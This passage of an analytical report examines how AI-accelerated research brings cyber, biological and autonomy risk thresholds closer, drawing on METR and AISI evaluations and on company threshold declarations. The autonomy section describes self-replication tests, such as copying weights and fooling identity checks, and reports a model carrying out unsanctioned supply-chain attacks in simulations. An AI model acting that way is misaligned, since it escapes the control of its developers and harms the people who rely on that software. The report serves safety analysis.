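No other company has let an outside evaluator publish anything comparable. For OpenAI, the main public estimate again comes from Greenblatt. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written in the spring before Anthropic announced Mythos, he estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. He expected Anthropic to be getting a larger speed-up overall because it had better internal models. One reader of Redwood Research's blog disagreed, finding OpenAI's public models better at difficult engineering and Claude better at long routine jobs. Both views are impressions, not measurements.

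OpenAI's decision in November to rate GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement points the same way, but it doesn't show how much progress has sped up, because a company could have a model at that level whether its progress had sped up a little or a lot. Google DeepMind defines one of its thresholds by the pace of its progress, so it presumably measures that pace, but there seems to be no public estimate.

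METR's figure of 1.4 for models from all developers is therefore the best indication of how widely the acceleration has spread, but it is ambiguous. Combining companies' figures can even show an acceleration that happened at none of them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example using revenue, a rough sign of how useful customers find the models. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of the total. Similarly, an index of the industry's best model could speed up because a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one.

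This affects who loses preparation time. If only Anthropic has doubled its pace, a dangerous capability may appear there much earlier than planned, while its rivals reach it on nearly the old schedule. Defenders would then have longer before the capability became widespread, if Anthropic kept its model secure.

### What people had expected

METR studied the consequences of faster AI research before it could measure the speed-up. Its pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, started from the premise that AI agents might match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade if trends continued. It also noted that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months once AI automates the research. In Todd's projection, Claude would be leading the research at one company by 2027.

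Forecasts of what models can do have tended to be too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon for software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a plausible range of 15 to 40 hours. METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the release of a model with a five-hour horizon. The true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative in March.

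Later attempts to measure the horizon ran into the same limit. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the most it could measure without new tasks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* instead estimated 87 hours by converting the model's score on the capabilities index into a time horizon. The two figures are compatible because 16 hours is a lower bound, but the gap shows how poorly the tests could measure the strongest models by the spring.

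Forecasts of the speed-up were too low as well. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's own team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI Futures Project had thought one of this size very unlikely. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks the companies had been saying as much for months. Researchers usually check a surprising result more carefully than a welcome one, so the METR team's surprise makes its conclusion somewhat more credible.

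Forecasters have underestimated AI progress over the past year, but people have overestimated how much AI speeds up their own work. Examples include developers in 2025 who thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down, and Anthropic staff who reported twelvefold gains. Someone estimating how many months remain before a threshold would do well to discount engineers' reports heavily and shorten forecasters' timelines.

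## Whether biological, cyber and autonomy thresholds come closer at the same rate

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled covers well-specified tasks, but developers don't define danger thresholds by performance on such tasks. The same doubling could therefore bring the cyber thresholds much closer and the biological ones only slightly closer.

### The part of the wait that faster research shortens

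Part of the wait for a threshold is the time models take to become good enough. Another part may be the time needed for physical work, new data, tests or people's decisions. Faster AI research shortens the first part but may not shorten the second. If the two parts last *M* and *W* months at the normal pace, and only the first speeds up, then at *s* times that pace the wait is *M* ÷ *s* + *W* months.

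Suppose a cyber threshold and a biological threshold are both 12 months away. The cyber threshold needs only better models, while 6 of the 12 months for the biological one are laboratory work that nobody can speed up. If AI research doubles its pace, the cyber threshold arrives after 6 months and the biological one after 6 ÷ 2 + 6 = 9 months. The same speed-up therefore brings the cyber threshold closer at twice the normal rate and the biological one at only 1.33 times.

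| Model-limited share of a 12-month wait | Wait at 1.5× | Wait at 2× | Wait at 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 8 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Three-quarters | 9 months | 7.5 months | 4.8 months |
| Half | 10 months | 9 months | 7.2 months |
| One quarter | 11 months | 10.5 months | 9.6 months |

The gap between the cyber and biological thresholds widens as research speeds up. At five times the normal pace, the cyber threshold arrives in under three months, but the biological threshold takes at least six months at any pace.

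This arithmetic assumes that the world-limited work starts only when the models are ready. If both can go on at once, the threshold is reached when the slower one finishes. Suppose the models need 12 months and some laboratory work needs 8. At the normal pace, the laboratory work finishes first, so its potential to delay the threshold goes unnoticed. At double pace, the models are ready in month 6, but the threshold isn't reached until month 8. A danger that has always grown in step with model ability can therefore fall behind it once research accelerates.

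Companies define most of their thresholds by what a model can do or help with, not by a completed attack, so the weeks an attacker would spend in a laboratory come after the threshold and don't delay it. Those weeks still give defenders some extra time that faster AI research doesn't remove. Before the threshold, the physical world matters mainly because models may need experimental data to learn from, and because people may need skills that are hard to learn from written advice, so a model must be much better before its help makes a difference.

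### Cyber

Feedback on software is quick and easy to get. An AI agent attacking a test system can run its exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), see whether it worked and try again, and developers can use the same signal to train the next model. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models increasing amounts of computation per task. The extra computation helped most where an agent could check its own work in this way, as in coding and cyber. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computation budget.

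AISI also tracks a time horizon for cyber tasks, using an 80 per cent success rate instead of the usual 50. In each task, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024, as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. A threshold that requires tasks eight times as long (three doublings) is 24 months away at the slower rate and about 14 months away at the faster one.

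Two models that AISI tested in the spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change, partly because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. A separate study by Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, also found an acceleration. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 onwards but every 5.7 months from 2024.

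These rates depend on how much computation the testers allow. AISI's standard limit is 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the best horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60 per cent steeper. For well-funded attackers, the threshold would be closer, and approaching faster, than the standard tests indicate.

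AISI also runs longer exercises in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. One is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second exercise, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These results are weaker evidence of what the models could do against well-defended targets, because the models started with access to the network and, as AISI notes, nobody was defending it.

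AI research and hacking draw on many of the same skills. AISI calculates from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure for cyber tasks. A company that trains its models to program better so they can speed up its research probably makes them better at hacking too. OpenAI has already placed one model at its Critical cyber level.

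Not all of the growth in cyber danger comes from better models. The danger can also rise because people spend more on attacks, even if AI research doesn't speed up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On an index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, widely used software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools.

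### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models outscored many experts on tests of biological knowledge some time ago. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as a researcher recalls in a note for METR (2026). AI also greatly helps beginners with work done on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus.

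Far fewer studies have tested what beginners can then do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus, using a harmless one. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and the other half had only the internet.

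Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help with keeping cells alive, as 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without, though this difference could be due to chance. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

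The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one, because so few people finished that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts had expected more people to finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists about the trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that those surveyed expected 27 per cent of people with AI to finish and 12 per cent of those without it. Forecasters overestimated what people could do with a model's help in this trial, although they have lately underestimated what models can do on a computer.

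One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up by doing a job or watching someone else do it. A beginner has to keep samples sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better at keeping cells alive, the only task on which enough people succeeded to test this.

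Tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that bad advice was also to blame, which better models could reduce. In one task, people had to choose DNA pieces from a list and a method for joining them, a problem that can be solved on a computer and has a right answer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded.

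Of the 48 people who started this task and failed, 31 had gone wrong before their laboratory skill could decide the outcome. If those 31 had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate as the people who spotted the right answer, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is probably too optimistic, since the people who spotted the right answer may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, a good deal of what looked like a physical barrier was a weakness of the 2025 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Model weaknesses therefore account for more of the delay in reaching the biological threshold than the headline result suggests.

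### What laboratory work still adds

Biological research remains much slower to automate than programming because answers take longer to check. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, often as soon as a model produces it. A biological test is slow and expensive, and it may answer only part of the question.

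Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown. The survey may over-represent keen AI users. Robots could eventually relieve the bottleneck, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

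Slow experiments also limit the data models could learn from. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI explained that everyday work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, whereas existing benchmarks rely on images selected for scientific papers. Much of what a troubleshooting assistant would need to know may never have been published. Current models also struggle to plan their own experiments. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which simulates real laboratories using mostly real data, the best model scored below 50 out of 100, and its most common mistake was to accept an explanation without running an experiment that could rule out the alternatives.

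But models can learn from laboratory results when people supply them. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, with the model proposing changes and analysing the results. Software skill can also increase biological danger in a way that avoids much of the physical bottleneck. Some of the most powerful tools in biology are specialised AI models, such as those that design proteins, and running them used to require a fair amount of programming. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding agents now let less experienced researchers use them. A company that speeds up progress only on its coding models would therefore still bring biological dangers somewhat closer.

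Testing is also slow. Most tests that companies can run quickly take place on paper. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes asking novices to write plans with help from its model or a competitor's, and acknowledges that this leaves out hands-on skill, troubleshooting, access to materials, and whether the plans would work. A trial in a real laboratory captures more, but the Active Site trial took eight weeks and its results appeared six months after it ended. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, effective compute would have tripled in those six months, and at double pace it would have grown ninefold. Cells won't grow faster when AI research speeds up, so laboratory trials will describe increasingly outdated models, and a model could become dangerous before a trial confirms it.

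### Autonomy

Autonomy tests mostly examine how long a task a model can finish alone, and whether it could survive and copy itself outside its developer's control. On long tasks, progress has been about as fast as in cyber. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, quotes Anthropic as saying that the length of task its models can reliably complete alone has doubled roughly every four months.

AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into steps. A model might have to copy a set of weights to another server, fool a simple identity check like those banks use, or set up working copies of itself across a network of computers. Models were improving quickly at self-replication by late 2025, according to Transformer's account of the first AISI *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tests are still simplified exercises, and passing them separately doesn't mean that a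 model could complete every step in sequence while somebody was trying to stop it.

Almost all of these steps happen on computers, so the ability to carry them out should grow with coding and hacking skill. When AI reaches Anthropic's sabotage threshold also depends on people, because the threshold requires access to sensitive assets. A company could withhold that access indefinitely, but tends to grant it when it automates its research.

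Suppose an autonomy threshold is 12 months away, with 6 months until the models are capable enough and another 6 until the company trusts them with its training systems. Doubling the pace of progress cuts the first 6 months to 3. If the company achieves that pace partly by giving the models access 3 months earlier than planned, the second period also falls to 3 months and the threshold arrives in month 6, as it would if it depended only on the models' capabilities. Laboratory work doesn't get faster in this way when AI companies hurry.

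A model also needs some inclination to misuse its abilities, and nobody knows whether that inclination grows with capability. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. One comparison doesn't establish a trend, and better training could reduce the behaviour while abilities keep improving. Inclination is harder to extrapolate than a time horizon, so forecasts of the autonomy threshold are less reliable even though the underlying skills are growing fast.

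### One general ability or many

The multiplier argument assumes that models that improve in general also improve at dangerous tasks. Benchmarks give this some support, because a model that does well on one usually does well on others. Epoch AI measured the correlation between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, and found a median of 0.73. For benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68, only a little lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

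Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything, which raises the correlation whatever the tests measure. More importantly for the multiplier, a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how fast each skill improves. If every new model beat the last one at both hacking and laboratory advice, the rankings would match perfectly, even if hacking skill doubled every four months and laboratory advice improved by a few per cent a year.

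In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, researchers looked for the combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the differences between models. The largest, to which every benchmark contributed positively, captured about half of the variation. Only one other stood out from noise, and only barely. It separated out models that were good at working through tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as "Claude". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become equally good at everything else.

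Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the large shared factor. There may be one deep ability, so that improving it makes the model better at every task. Or there may be many separate abilities that rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them. If there is one deep ability, faster research brings every danger closer, though each still has its own real-world limits. If there are many, faster research mainly brings closer the dangers that resemble what the company is working on. The pattern in Claude's scores is some evidence for separate abilities, but Epoch AI does not consider it strong.

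Mythos Preview offers a rough test. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that, on Anthropic's general index, the model gained in two months what had previously taken about six, putting it roughly four months ahead of schedule. On Epoch AI's cyber index it was about seven months ahead, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13. General and cyber ability jumped together, and the cyber jump may have been larger. But Anthropic's benchmarks may favour the same kinds of task as the cyber tests, in which case the shared jump could reflect either general progress or gains on those tasks alone.

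For biology, the nearest equivalent is *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 per cent and the others between 34.1 and 47.1. The models differed in overall score but were good at the same areas of biology, so skill at reasoning about laboratory work seems to rise as a whole. The benchmark doesn't show whether it rises as fast as coding skill. None of this evidence comes from work in the laboratory, where the models of 2025 helped far less than their test scores suggested.

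### Which danger comes closer fastest

Faster AI research probably brings the cyber thresholds closer fastest, the autonomy thresholds almost as fast, and the biological thresholds most slowly. In the first table, cyber belongs in or near the top row. Biology could belong in any of the other three rows, because nobody has measured how much of the wait for its thresholds comes from real-world limits.

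The evidence that AI is advancing faster in cyber than in biology is fairly good. Two groups measured rapid and accelerating progress on cyber tasks, the nature of software readily explains that progress, and the largest laboratory trial in biology found at most a modest effect from AI. The size of the gap is much less certain, because even that trial was small and its models are now out of date. If a repeat with the models of late 2026 found that three or four times as many beginners succeeded with AI as without it, most of the case for expecting the biology threshold to come last would be gone.

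Placing the autonomy threshold between the other two is little more than a guess. Autonomy skills are improving about as fast as cyber skills, but the threshold also depends on how much access companies give models and how the models behave once they have it. A company that rushed to automate its research could cross the autonomy threshold before any cyber threshold, while a cautious one could put off crossing it for years.

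The threshold that AI approaches fastest may not be the first it crosses, because some thresholds started out closer. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological and chemical misuse when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training cause such harm. Progress toward the biological threshold may speed up the least of the three, and biology may still be among the first areas to need safeguards.

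## Whether AI research capability gives early warning of other dangers

If AI could speed up its own development before it could help anyone make a weapon, developers could treat research ability as an early warning of every other danger they track. This was part of Anthropic's reason for adding an AI research threshold in 2024. Developers have since declared or suspected enough threshold crossings to test this idea, and so far the AI research threshold has come after the others.

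### What a useful warning needs

A useful leading indicator has to change early enough for people to measure it and act before the event it warns of. It also shouldn't give so many false alarms that people learn to ignore it.

Faster research leaves a company less time to act on an early warning. Suppose a company sets a threshold for research ability, and when it passes that threshold, the first model able to coach a graduate through making a pathogen still needs nine times more effective compute. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, that model is 12 months away, and at double the pace it is 6 months away. If the company takes four months to notice that it has passed the threshold, the time left to act falls from 8 months to 2. At five times the pace, the dangerous model arrives after 2.4 months, before the company notices that it has passed the threshold.

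A developer could realistically take four months to declare that it has crossed an AI research threshold. METR thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July 2026, and Anthropic declared that it had on 10 November.

### Shared skills or faster research

A model's research ability could give early warning of other dangers because research and other dangerous tasks need the same skills. A model that can work out why a training run failed can probably also work out why a server is vulnerable. A company can use this warning only if it measures what its models can do.

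Skills that improve together don't reach their thresholds in any particular order. On AISI's figures, time horizons for software and cyber tasks both double every four to five months. If a research threshold required week-long tasks and a cyber threshold required four-week tasks, models would reach the research threshold about nine months earlier, because four weeks is two doublings of one week. If the task lengths were swapped, models would reach the cyber threshold first. The lead time for cyber therefore depends largely on where developers set their thresholds.

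The link to other sciences looks looser. For its August risk report, Anthropic asked people in several fields how much AI had sped up their work (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). One person in robotics put the gain at 10 per cent. In biotechnology, AI had hardly shortened development, mainly because of physical bottlenecks but also because people had not yet reorganised their work around it. AI research seems to be ahead of these fields, as Anthropic expected in 2024, but the evidence comes from very few interviews and doesn't show whether the others will follow in one year or ten.

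AI research ability could also give early warning because faster research makes every danger arrive sooner. This warning applies to models a company hasn't built yet, and to get it, the company has to measure the pace of its progress.

As Anthropic defines it, though, this warning leaves out some accelerations that matter to defenders, because its threshold requires automation to be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic doesn't believe AI caused the jump in ability that came with its Mythos models, yet that jump put cyber ability about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's index. A hospital running old software had that much less time to prepare, whether people or AI made the discovery.

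An alarm based on the pace of AI progress alone, whatever its cause, might have worked better, but the evidence of a faster pace came too late to use. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones, and Anthropic strengthened its biological safeguards in May 2025. Epoch AI did not publish the analysis that established the faster trend until April 2026.

### The order so far

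OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Less than four weeks later, it had confirmed them (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). The table lists both dates with the companies' other main declarations.

| Date | Company | Danger | What the company declared or suspected |
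|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Biological | Could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, and added safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biological | Treated ChatGPT agent as High |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic | AI research | Judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, with growing difficulty |
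| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | AI research | Estimated that progress had not yet doubled |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber | Placed Astra at Critical |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | AI research | Rated GPT-6.2 Astra High |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | AI research | Determined that it had met the threshold |

At Anthropic, the AI research declaration came almost 18 months after the biological safeguards. At OpenAI, the High rating for self-improvement came about 16 months after the first High rating for biology, nine months after the first for cyber and two months after the Critical rating for cyber. These declarations came too late to give early warning of the dangers above them in the table.

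Part of the reason is that the companies required more proof for some dangers than for others. Anthropic added its biological safeguards because it couldn't rule out the danger. OpenAI paused some internal development in August for the same kind of reason, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its lower AI research threshold, the automation of entry-level research work, was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Despite this doubt, it concluded that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold. It did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage as a precaution.

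If Anthropic had treated its doubt about AI research capability as it treated its doubt about biology, its first AI research warning would have come nine months earlier than it did, and about six months before OpenAI suspected Critical cyber ability. The warning would still have come almost nine months after the biological safeguards.

The companies also set some thresholds much higher than others. One version of Anthropic's AI research threshold requires that a model could replace the company's whole research staff, while its lower biological threshold requires that a model could help a science graduate make a known weapon. A model would probably reach the biological threshold first.

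OpenAI's order is harder to explain in this way. Its High level for self-improvement is roughly a strong engineering assistant for every researcher. That sounds easier to achieve than finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, yet OpenAI declared the cyber level first. This may be partly because cyber capability is easier to measure. An attack on a test system either works or doesn't, whereas OpenAI has to estimate how much an AI assistant adds to a researcher's output. Its models could have reached the High level for self-improvement some time before the company was ready to say so.

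Anthropic's record can't show whether AI research capability or dangerous cyber capability came first, because the company has no cyber threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes their cyber abilities as the strongest of any model Anthropic had released. The company judged the models' effect on the speed of its own research to be in line with existing trends.

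Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In April, Anthropic had clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers, because the earlier wording was ambiguous. If it had meant productivity, Kwa's estimate of a researcher speed-up of about 2.5 would have put the company over the threshold by the spring, while Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 would not have.

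Mowshowitz expects companies to keep adjusting their thresholds. He thinks that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even then. Developers do need to be able to correct a badly worded rule, but a threshold is less useful to outsiders as a warning if the company can change it just before a model crosses it.

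### When Anthropic met its threshold

The evidence in Anthropic's August report ran up to 15 July. Zinner quotes the company's conclusion that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR's own calculation gave 1.97, and the dispute was over whether the true figure was just under or just over 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but reported that most of the relevant researchers, both its own and Anthropic's, leaned towards thinking the company had not.

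As published estimates of its pace rose that autumn, Anthropic also changed what it told investors. In its first securities filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, and it removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

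In between, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model itself had not met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly because METR had estimated a near-doubling only days earlier. Anthropic was probably right that the model could not replace its researchers. The company wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so, and METR (2026), after testing the model in September, also thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. But Mowshowitz has a point, because the policy has a second condition, about the pace of the whole company, and someone who read only the system card could easily have concluded that the threshold had still not been met.

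Anthropic's policy allows it to declare the threshold reached based on expected progress, as it did here, because a company that waits to observe a doubling will act late. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators." By the time a faster trend appears in benchmark scores, the research behind the models tested is finished.

A warning based on expectations could therefore come early, but it's hard to tell whether this one did. Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment, and Zinner points out that it didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's central estimate for October was already about double, so the declaration seems to have come around the time of the doubling or a little after it.

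Anthropic regards the doubling as only a "potential early warning" of something much larger. According to Mowshowitz, the danger Anthropic has in mind is AI progress that speeds itself up until effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If normal growth is ninefold a year, an illustrative baseline, then a thousandfold is only about 3.1 times the normal pace (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 9) and ten-billionfold is about 10.5 times. The doubling is near the bottom of this range, and METR's upper estimate of 3 for October nearly reaches the lower end of the danger that the threshold is supposed to warn about.

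The warning also has to reach the people who could act on it. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A health ministry or software maintainer would have had to read an amendment to a share prospectus to learn that AI progress at the company had probably doubled.

### Tests that no longer register progress

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's most clear-cut tests of research ability are now saturated. These tests therefore no longer give warning, just as models approach the level the company is worried about.

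METR had the same trouble because only five of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do, but did not find an upper limit. METR still judged the model unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment on the model's poor choices in an open-ended research task and information from Anthropic, as well as on the scores.

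In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR asked the company for evidence that was more of a leading indicator. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A company that watches only for full automation would get no warning of a partial speed-up.

Anthropic's August report included a new measure, CoBench, that might do better. It consists of problems that Anthropic's staff faced and solved, and the model has to find the root cause of each. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview solved reliably. It thinks a model that could fully substitute for its researchers would score about 85 per cent.

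| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's mark for full substitution | 85% |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 is an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Its CoBench score is 22 points below the maximum, so the benchmark can still measure progress. But Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, even though CoBench removed problems that Mythos Preview solved easily, which should have lowered the older model's score. And Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capabilities index, or about a month of progress, which seems too little for a gain of 12.5 points on CoBench. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic trained Model 2 for internal research and neglected its general skills. If so, scores on a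 test of research ability can jump without any other danger coming much closer, and anyone relying on shared skills to predict those dangers would get a false alarm.

Contests without a top score avoid saturation. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, for example, even a very capable model can usually reduce the training time further. METR relied mainly on this contest, and on information from Anthropic, in judging that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. But such contests measure only research whose results are easy to score.

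### OpenAI's leading and lagging indicators

Critics object that both of OpenAI's indicators for Critical self-improvement come too late. The leading indicator is a superhuman research scientist, and the lagging indicator is a sustained fivefold pace of AI progress.

OpenAI's lagging indicator is the easier one to criticise. Earlier estimates that around three years' worth of progress could accumulate before OpenAI met it assume that the pace jumps straight to fivefold. If the pace rises gradually, even more progress accumulates. Suppose the pace doubles today, rises to three times the baseline after three months, four times after six and five times after nine, and that the "several months" for which the fivefold pace must last means six. OpenAI would then meet the indicator in month 15, after 57 months of ordinary progress. On the same path, a company using Anthropic's doubling condition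 might notice in month 4 that the condition had been met, allowing for the same delay as before.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Progress doubles |
| 4 | A company using a doubling as its threshold notices that it has crossed it |
| 6.8 | Models reach a danger threshold that was 27 times away in effective compute |
| 10.8 | Models reach a danger threshold that was 729 times away |
| 15 | OpenAI meets its lagging indicator |

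OpenAI would learn from the lagging indicator that it had already passed both danger thresholds, the nearer one eight months earlier. The doubling would give nearly three months' warning of the nearer threshold and almost seven months' warning of the farther one.

Measuring the fivefold pace would also be difficult, because OpenAI would first have to choose a measure of generational improvement. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms for initial training double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. With a baseline this uncertain, a company might need data from a long period to be confident of even a fivefold change.

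The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, could come earlier, but OpenAI doesn't specify a test for it. It would also be a poor early warning, since a company that had one would probably have handed much of its research to it already. Outside testers could help to notice sooner that a model is nearing this capability, but in the spring OpenAI had outside organisations test GPT-5.5 only for biological and cyber dangers, not for self-improvement.

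OpenAI never meant the Critical level to be the first warning, and it declared the High level in November. The criticism still matters, mainly because the framework requires a halt to development at the Critical level. If OpenAI recognised that level only through the lagging indicator, models could cross several other thresholds before the requirement applied.

### Thresholds still ahead

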